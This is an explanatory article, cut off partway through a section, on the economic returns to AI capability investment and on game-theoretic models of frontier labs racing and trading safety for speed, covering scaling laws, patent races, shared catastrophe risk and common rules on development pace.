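# Economic returns to AI capability investment and the incentive to scale fast and take risks

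## What returns to AI investment means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend money on chips, data centers, electricity and researchers to make their models more capable. The return to that investment is whatever the added capability brings, including revenue for the company, savings and new products for its customers, and sometimes harm to people who had no part in the decision. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Economists and AI researchers disagree over how large a frontier lab's returns are, who receives them, and whether they lead labs to move faster and accept more risk than the labs would choose if they decided together.

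Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build data centers for their own models and for other labs. They expect their capital spending to total more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

### From a dollar to a profit

Money spent on AI capability goes through several conversions before it produces a return. It buys chips and the power to run them. The chips perform computation, some of which goes into training a model. Training lowers the model's prediction error, a model with lower error can do more useful things, and people pay for some of those things. The lab's profit is what they pay minus its costs. Each conversion has its own rate, and the rates change for different reasons.

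Chips provide 37 percent more computation per dollar each year, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Hao and Merrill (2026) build on in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much computation after a little over two years. Better training methods also let developers achieve more with the same budget. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

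The next link, from training compute (the total amount of computation that goes into training a model) to prediction error, is the one researchers have measured best. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its prediction error, or loss, records how far off the predictions are. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking that error to the model's size, its training data and its training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest form:

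$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is compute (or size, or data), $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $C$ gets, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers that researchers fit to experiments. Because $\alpha$ is small, large multiples of compute reduce the loss only modestly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published the first systematic scaling laws for language models in 2020, estimated exponents of about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) translates these into a fall in loss of a few percent for each doubling. With an exponent of 0.076, halving the loss through size alone would take a model about nine thousand times larger.

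Later estimates count only the error above the floor and put both exponents near 0.3. Suppose a lab starts with one unit of compute and 100 points of removable error. Doubling both the model's size and its data quadruples the compute to four units and removes about 19 points. Doubling both again raises the compute to sixteen units and removes about 15 more. The first step added three units and the second added twelve, so each added unit removed about a fifth as much error in the second step. This is an example of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of input adds less output than the one before.

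But the input in that example is compute, and labs pay in dollars. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) interprets the scaling law as a statement about ratios that relates error to compute but doesn't specify how efficiently a lab obtains the compute. If compute becomes four times cheaper between the two rounds, the sixteen-unit run costs what the four-unit run would have cost at the earlier price.

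Prediction error is of no use to a customer, who wants the model to do something. For a fixed body of training text, lower error goes with greater ability across a wide variety of tasks, though *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cautions that the curve differs greatly from task to task and that ability does not always rise as error falls. At this link returns can increase. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, where one mistake ruins the whole. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it finishes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and the longest task it completes with probability $s$ is

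$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If $s$ is one half, a model that errs on 1 percent of steps can complete tasks of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent raises that to 138 steps, and halving it again raises it to 277. The second halving adds 139 steps, compared with 69 for the first, even though it improves accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point rather than half.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, and neither assumption holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave several open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) a list pairing words with whole numbers, then asked them to keep a running total of the matching numbers as the words came in one by one. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. This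 was partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes, a problem that largely disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, as the argument requires, but each model family came in at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law.

It is a further assumption that longer tasks bring proportionally more revenue. Sinha and colleagues state it conditionally, reasoning that employers often pay people for their time. Customers may also want a model to succeed much more than half the time. By the same formula, a model that errs on one step in a thousand can complete 693 steps half the time, but only about ten steps 99 percent of the time. Sales can also lag well behind ability. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research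 settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely.

Hao and Merrill put the whole chain into one model of a firm. The firm's profit is

$$\pi = p\,t - \frac{6nd + 2nt}{E}$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it sells, $p$ the price of each, $n$ the model's size in parameters, $d$ the amount of training data and $E$ the computation a dollar buys. The term $6nd$ is the computation for training and $2nt$ the computation for serving customers. Each potential customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, and the spread of those minimums determines how quickly willingness to pay climbs as quality improves.

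A lot depends on that spread. In the most generous case that Hao and Merrill allow, willingness to pay rises linearly with quality. A better model then sells more copies at a higher price, so revenue grows with roughly the square of quality. Quadrupling the compute, which improves quality by about 23 percent, would raise revenue by about half, ignoring serving costs. In their default case, willingness to pay rises only with the logarithm of quality, and training budgets could profitably grow by at most a factor of 4.1 a year. Hao and Merrill compare this ceiling with the actual trend, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute, and find the trend too fast. But this compares growth in dollars with growth in computation. Computation per dollar grows 37 percent a year, so five times the computation takes only about 3.6 times the dollars, which is under the ceiling. This doesn't establish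 that the spending is profitable, since the ceiling can only rule out growth rates above it.

The claim that returns are diminishing is incomplete without specifying which return is meant. Each additional unit of compute can remove less error even as each unit of error removed adds more to the length of tasks a model can complete. Revenue per dollar spent can rise or fall.

### Marginal and average returns

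Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion on a line of models and earns $30 billion from it. Its average return is three dollars for each dollar spent. Its marginal return, which is what one more unit of spending brings in, may be much lower. Perhaps the next billion would add $1.2 billion. The lab should still spend it if the $1.2 billion covers the billion and the cost of raising it. It should stop when the next billion would bring in less than it costs, even though the average return would still be high.

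A lab can also be losing money overall and still be right to spend more. If it has spent $10 billion and expects to earn only $8 billion, it should still spend another $1 billion if that would improve the model enough to earn $2 billion more, because the first $10 billion is gone either way. A lab's overall profit or loss is therefore weak evidence of whether it should expand or cut back.

A firm can still profit from investing more when its marginal return is falling, as long as that return exceeds the cost. If the return on an extra dollar drops from five dollars to two, the dollar is still worth spending. Cheaper chips and better training methods also keep delaying the point at which further investment becomes unprofitable. But the marginal return is hard to know in advance. Scaling laws help with this, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) observe in *Concentrating Intelligence* that they reduce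 the uncertainty companies face when they invest. They reduce only the technical uncertainty, however, so a lab can forecast its next model's prediction error well and still forecast its sales badly.

### Economies of scale

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the lab pays once whether one person uses the model or a billion do. Korinek and Vipra add a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use and a low variable cost for each answer. If, for illustration, training costs $1 billion and serving a user costs $10 a year, a lab with ten million users needs $110 from each to break even in a year, while a lab with a billion users needs $11. This is an economy of scale, meaning that average cost falls as output rises, and it puts newcomers with few customers at a disadvantage. The same model can also write code, check a contract and plan a holiday, so the lab spreads its training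 cost over many markets as well as many users.

The effect has limits because some ways of improving a model also make each use of it more expensive. In Hao and Merrill's formula, the cost of serving a customer rises with the size of the model, and newer models often do a lot of extra computation before they answer.

### Who gains and who bears the cost

The private return to an investment is what the investor gets, while the social return counts gains and losses to everyone. If a coding assistant saves a firm $1,000 a month and the lab charges $200, the firm keeps $800, which is part of the social return but not the lab's private return. Competition between labs shifts more of the gain to customers. Korinek and Vipra noted that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

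An externality is a benefit or harm that an action brings to people other than the one who takes it. Labs may invest too little because they can't charge for the benefit others get from the useful methods they publish. They may also invest too much, or too fast, because when they raise the chance of a catastrophe, most of the added risk falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this second effect for labs racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. With three equal labs, one lab's haste therefore endangers three businesses, but the lab considers only its own. A cartel that considered all three would still ignore everyone else's losses, so Gan distinguishes the labs' joint optimum from the social one.

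Some private gains also add nothing to the total. Suppose three equal labs are competing for a market worth $100 billion in revenue to the winner. One spends an extra $1 billion to speed up, which raises its chance of winning by three percentage points. Its expected revenue rises by $3 billion, and its rivals' combined expected revenue falls by the same amount. If all three labs do this, their chances stay the same and each is $1 billion poorer. Similarly, in Gan's contest, no lab's odds would change if every lab arrived a month earlier.

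People often conflate three questions about returns to AI investment: whether spending on capability pays at all, whether it pays more to be first, and whether the spender bears the risk. The second depends on the prize gap, which is how much more the first lab to reach a capability earns than those that arrive later. The answers can differ, since a monopolist might earn a fortune from bigger models with no rivals, and a lab might race for first place in a market where the competitors as a group lose money. Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly, so their results apply only to whether spending pays. Gan leaves revenue from customers during the race out of the labs' objective, so that model covers the prize gap and the risk but not whether the data centers will earn back their cost.

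### Where the main positions part

According to the race argument, the winner gets a disproportionate share of the reward while everyone bears the danger, so each lab moves faster than the labs would jointly choose. Others reply that accidents lose a company customers and money and expose it to legal trouble, so the profit motive also rewards caution. Proponents of the intelligence-explosion argument think AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, which could turn a small lead into an enormous one. The economist Robin Hanson expects the gains from much faster growth to spread across the whole economy rather than stay within one lab. Still others expect diminishing returns, with each advance costing so much more than the last that spending slows without anyone restraining it.

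Much of this disagreement is about how much useful ability grows with spending on compute. If it keeps growing as fast as spending, or faster, the diminishing-returns argument fails and the stakes are higher under every other position. A separate dispute is over whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Hao and Merrill leave out this possibility, which could invalidate their ceilings.

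Hanson and the proponents of the race argument disagree about who keeps the gains, since racing to be first makes sense only if the winner can keep a good part of them. The race argument and the argument for caution disagree about whether competition lowers safety. Both assume that labs want profit, but they differ on whether a close rival makes a lab expect to lose more from a delay or from an accident.

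## The case that competition for first place makes labs move too fast

### Patent races

The economics of racing to a discovery comes from the study of patents. A patent goes to whoever makes a discovery first, so a close second may earn nothing. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several identical firms competing for such a prize. Each firm decides how much to spend on research. Spending more makes a discovery likelier in any given month, luck settles the rest, and the first firm to succeed collects the whole reward. A firm that spends $x$ expects a profit of

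$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x) + a + r}\,W - x$$

where $h(x)$ is the rate at which its spending produces discoveries, $a$ is its rivals' combined rate, $r$ is the interest rate and $W$ is what the prize is worth on the day of the discovery.

When a firm spends more, the discovery tends to come sooner, which benefits the firms as a group. The spending also raises the firm's chance of winning at its rivals' expense, which adds nothing to the group's total gain. Each firm weighs both benefits to itself, so each spends more than the firms would choose if they decided together.

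Suppose, as an extreme case, that a prize is worth 100 and loses no value while firms wait, and that each firm's discovery rate equals its spending. Together, the firms would do best to spend next to nothing. But two rivals would spend 25 each, wasting half the prize's value on the contest to win it. Three would spend about 22 each, or 67 in total, and four about 19 each, or 75 in total. In Loury's more general model, each added rival likewise lowers what any one firm spends but brings the discovery sooner. Loury also found that too many firms enter, because part of a newcomer's expected profit comes from reducing the existing firms' chances of winning.

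None of this shows that society would want less research. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) notes that studies find research benefits society more than it benefits the firms that pay for it. For an ordinary invention, a race that wastes some of the firms' money could still bring the pace closer to what society would choose. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found only that competition can push research past the socially best speed; they also found that it can do so while firms take too little risk. But by risk they meant the chance that a line of research fails, which mostly hurts the firm paying for it, so their result is no reassurance about dangers that fall on everyone.

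Gilbert also concludes that, in economic theory, competition can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to innovate. If an inventor can shut out imitators, more competition generally strengthens it. One reason, which the economist Kenneth Arrow gave in 1962 for cost-reducing inventions, is that a monopolist loses the profits from its old technology when it switches to a new one. For example, if a monopolist earns 40 from its current technology and would earn 100 from the next, it gains only 60 by inventing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. If rivals can soon copy or rediscover the invention, more competition generally weakens the incentive, because each firm expects a smaller share of the market.

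How hard firms race also depends on how close they are. In Loury's model, a firm that has done research for years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that has spent the same amount but started yesterday, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model firms whose chances improve with experience. They consider research that would be profitable for one firm but not for two if both carried on to the end. Even a tiny head start can then end the race. The leader will reach the point where continuing is profitable before the follower does. The follower foresees that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once.

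Competition returns if the follower can jump ahead, perhaps by making an early breakthrough or by catching up before the leader notices. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. The race argument should therefore apply best to labs that are close together and learn about each other's progress only after a delay.

### Adding a catastrophe that everyone shares

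Firms that lose a patent race lose money, but the winner's haste doesn't threaten their existing business. In a race with a shared hazard, one lab's speed also creates a risk of catastrophe that everyone bears.

In an example with illustrative numbers, two labs each choose to be fast or careful. The winner earns 100, the loser earns 20, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Labs moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but if only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time. Each fast lab adds an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

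If both labs are careful, each expects 60. If only one speeds up, the 10 percent chance of catastrophe reduces what it expects from 84 to 75.6, while its careful rival expects 32.4. If both speed up, they again have even odds of winning, but they avoid catastrophe only 81 percent of the time, so each expects 48.6.

| | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 10% | 19% |
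| Payoffs with prizes of 100 and 20 | 60 each | 75.6 (fast), 32.4 (careful) | 48.6 each |
| Payoffs with prizes of 65 and 55 | 60 each | 56.7 (fast), 51.3 (careful) | 48.6 each |

With prizes of 100 for first place and 20 for second, a lab gets 75.6 by being fast rather than 60 by being slow if its rival is slow, and 48.6 rather than 32.4 if its rival is fast. So both labs race and each gets 48.6, although each would have got 60 if both had been slow.

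If the prizes are 65 and 55, the total is still 120, but each lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 60 by being careful and 56.7 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 51.3 by being careful and 48.6 by being fast. The choice changes because the gap between the prizes has fallen from 80 to 10. With a total of 120, being fast is better against any rival if the gap is above about 22, and being careful is better against any rival if it is under 20. In between, each lab does best by copying the other. Multiplying both prizes by ten would change none of these choices, so a larger total return doesn't by itself make labs move fast.

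When first place is worth much more than second, labs will accept a lot of danger. With prizes of 100 and 20, both labs would still race if each fast lab added a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, even though together they would have a 48 percent chance of destroying everything they were competing for. These payoffs count only the labs' own losses. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source. They also describe a choice much like the one in the example, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

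### How many rivals, and how much they know

Labs can cut safety by degrees, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far they would cut it. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls $e$ enmity. For a company, it corresponds to the prize gap as a fraction of the winner's prize.

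Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win, so the gain is $\epsilon se/\mu$. The cost is an extra $\epsilon$ of disaster risk in the one case out of $n$ where the team wins anyway, or $\epsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

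$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety falls as the prize gap grows and as teams join. It rises with $\mu$, because if skill mostly decides the race, skimping on precautions gains a team little.

Better-informed teams take more risk. Take $e = 1$, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and $\mu = 2$, so that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as what a team gains by dropping every precaution. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

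| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut safety to stay in front. In this model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capability matters little and the prize gap is small, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Halving the prize gap lowers the risk with two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent.

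Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can make disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 6$, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

The teams lose by racing, as in the two-lab example. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two fully informed teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety.

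The exact percentages in this model don't mean much, since nobody knows how to measure $\mu$ for a real lab. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If labs can cause one before anyone wins, every additional lab is another source of danger, and the exception for weak teams looks less reassuring.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes competing companies cutting safety until winning is barely of positive value even to the winner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that labs can go further. In their model, labs divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Above a critical number of labs, they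 keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a lab's leaders value winning at 100, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at minus 200, and AGI carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe whoever builds it. Even if their lab were certain to win, the expected value would be minus 20, so they would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out has an expected value of minus 80, while competing with even odds of winning has an expected value of minus 50. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, the labs "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a rule that also binds their rivals would spare them a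 race they don't want.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that when the same total resources are split among more labs, each lab puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe. Giving every lab more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes catastrophe less likely if there are few labs and more likely if there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few labs, since those labs would put less into safety as well as speed.

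### How much faster

These models explain why labs would race but not how many months competition removes. Gan tries to estimate this with a model of a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, and by the end of the period the same compute advances capability ten times as fast as at the start.

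Labs that put half their compute into research finish in 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months, because a slower lab reaches the later stages with more compute.

The danger consists of state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research lowers both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64 percent. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to state hazard there. If safety research didn't reduce the danger, delay would only add to it, and there would be no reason to slow any lab, even through a common rule (one limit on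 development speed that binds every lab).

Gan compares what one more month of delay is worth to a single lab and to the industry. Suppose that if all $N$ labs took a month longer, the total hazard over the takeoff period would fall by $V$. If one lab did so alone, it would fall by only $V/N$. Delay costs every lab $r$, the monthly rate at which it discounts later profits. A lab that delays alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. A racing lab therefore accepts the month only if

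$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

while a common rule accepts it whenever $V \ge r$, since a delay that every lab shares changes nobody's odds.

Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 percent a month and $\pi$ at one half. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 55 percent. The racing lab's threshold is then about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the externality (the lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

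| Situation | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

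Under the common rule, labs almost stop capability research and let safety knowledge accumulate for years. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent, so most of the benefit in this scenario comes from a much longer slowdown.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which problem is fixed first. If the prize stops depending on speed but each lab still ignores its rivals' exposure, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If instead each lab first takes full account of the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every private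 gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

### What would slow the race

Having fewer labs helps in Gan's model. The threshold for accepting a month of delay is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, by which point the labs devote everything except their safety budget to research. Gan holds the total danger at a given pace constant as labs are added. Each lab keeps its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily speed up as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

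Complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models. A lab that sped up alone would bring its own arrival forward by only a third as much as if every lab had sped up, and would raise the danger by a third as much, so it would weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the industry does. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and either practice gives them a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

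One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it adopts the rule's pace, its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, when one company credibly commits to more caution, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that if one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and speed up when it is less. In Gan's main scenario the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown, though they do respond to a larger one.

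Requiring more safety research helps, but labs undo part of the gain. If all three labs use 25 percent of their compute for safety instead of 5 percent, they raise research from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. The same safety effort under a common rule would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the race about as fast as before.

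### How far to trust the numbers

Several of the most striking numbers are inputs to the model rather than findings. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 18 months and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Discounting and the externality together explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent threshold, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If labs would in fact race less hard in this situation, the contest is weaker than Gan assumes. The calculation is better evidence about what would slow such a race than about whether one is under way.

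Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 to a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. The racing threshold falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the threshold under a common rule. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if it is done first and 44 percent when averaged over the two possible orders, so by the average, the externality matters more than the contest.

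The calibration fails if the risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the externality alone then push labs past the 50 percent research share. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates, which include futures without one. Still, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has less reason to worry about the race. Gan's figures imply that at that level a common rule would set research at about a quarter of compute and delay arrival by roughly four months relative to the 18-month pace.

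The calibration also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share. Packing the same danger into fewer months makes each month of exposure worse, which gives labs more reason to hurry through. Labs still race in these shorter takeoffs. If the contest keeps its original strength and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, they put 95 percent of their compute into research. With a 36-month takeoff they choose 33 percent, and their chance of catastrophe is still 66 percent, compared with 3.8 percent under a common rule.

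Labs in Gan's model also choose a research share only once, and labs in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make a single decision too. Real labs can watch a rival and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this can sometimes sustain a slower pace without any rule.

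## The case that profit also gives labs reasons for caution

### A catastrophe would end the lab's own profits

A lab that causes a catastrophe loses its own business along with everyone else's, so even a lab that cares only about money has a reason to avoid one. In the example of two labs competing for prizes of 100 and 20, both labs raced when each fast lab added a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If each added a high enough chance, they would no longer both race.

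| Danger each fast lab adds | Payoff against a careful rival | Payoff against a fast rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 careful, 75.6 fast | 32.4 careful, 48.6 fast | Both race |
| 30% | 60 careful, 58.8 fast | 25.2 careful, 29.4 fast | Both careful or both racing |
| 45% | 60 careful, 46.2 fast | 19.8 careful, 18.15 fast | Both careful |

At 30 percent, each lab does best by copying the other. If both are careful, speeding up alone would lower a lab's payoff from 60 to 58.8, and if both are racing, slowing down alone would lower it from 29.4 to 25.2. At 45 percent, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

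With these prizes, the behavior changes at about 29 and 40 percent. With prizes of 65 and 55, it changes at about 5 percent. Fear of losing the business therefore restrains labs at a much lower percentage when the prize gap is small.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges in a model where two firms observe each other and can switch at any moment to any speed between a pause and a full race. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate $g$, measured as a fraction of racing speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard grows with its distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits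 grow at rate $\alpha$ for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ for each unit its rival adds.

The firms can race, or they can pace, which means advancing together only as fast as the threshold does. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single constant hazard and compare it with two cutoffs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\,\alpha$$

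The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below it, the firms race. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is above it, a firm is better off pacing even when its rival races, so both firms pace. Between the two cutoffs, the firms can end up either racing or pacing.

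Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year, that a racing rival lowers them by 10 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent. Faster safety progress makes restraint more profitable because firms give up less growth by pacing.

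In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in the two-lab example, firms can avoid a race that neither wants, because each can respond when the other speeds up. They can sustain pacing whenever pacing together earns them at least as much as racing together. But between the cutoffs they can also get stuck in a race that both dislike, because neither wants to slow down alone. In one numerical case, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout.

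Firms also have to start pacing early. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a firm that stops is still exposed until safety catches up. If safety is far behind, pausing gives up too much growth for too little protection, and firms keep racing even when they would have paced themselves from a better starting point.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, new capability stays hidden until a firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm can race unseen during the lag and gain a lead that its rival can't erase. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent, if the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year and the hazard is constant at 6 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about two years. With a hazard of 5.2 percent, the lag has to be shorter than about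 five months. Above 10 percent, they can pace however long the lag is. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard in this version, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium here that permits threats a firm wouldn't want to carry out. They suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

### How much danger is enough

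Firms in these models hold back to protect their own profits, so a lot of danger can remain. With cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent, a hazard of 4 percent a year leads only to racing, yet over ten years it adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count only the two firms' losses, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they took some account of losses to others. In the two-lab example, if outsiders would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, a lab that adds a 10 percent danger imposes an expected loss of 1,000 on them, which is not included in the lab's payoff of 75.6.

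Labs also act on the danger they perceive, which may be lower than the real danger. Some employees are very worried, and one at Anthropic put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* But 10 percent is well below the 29 percent at which caution becomes stable in the example with the wide prize gap, and one lab's speed presumably adds only part of the total danger.

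One optimistic lab can also lead a worried lab to race. Suppose one lab thinks each fast lab adds a 5 percent danger, and the other thinks it adds 35 percent. The optimistic lab will be fast whatever its rival does. The worried lab would be careful if its rival were, because it would expect 60 from being careful and 54.6 from being fast. But against a fast rival it expects 23.4 from being careful and 25.4 from being fast, so it is fast too. It would be careful in that case only if it put the danger above 40 percent.

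The leading labs may be especially optimistic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence thrives in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Trout also expects a winner's curse, in which the firms that invest most heavily tend to be those that most underestimate the costs.

### What customers pay for

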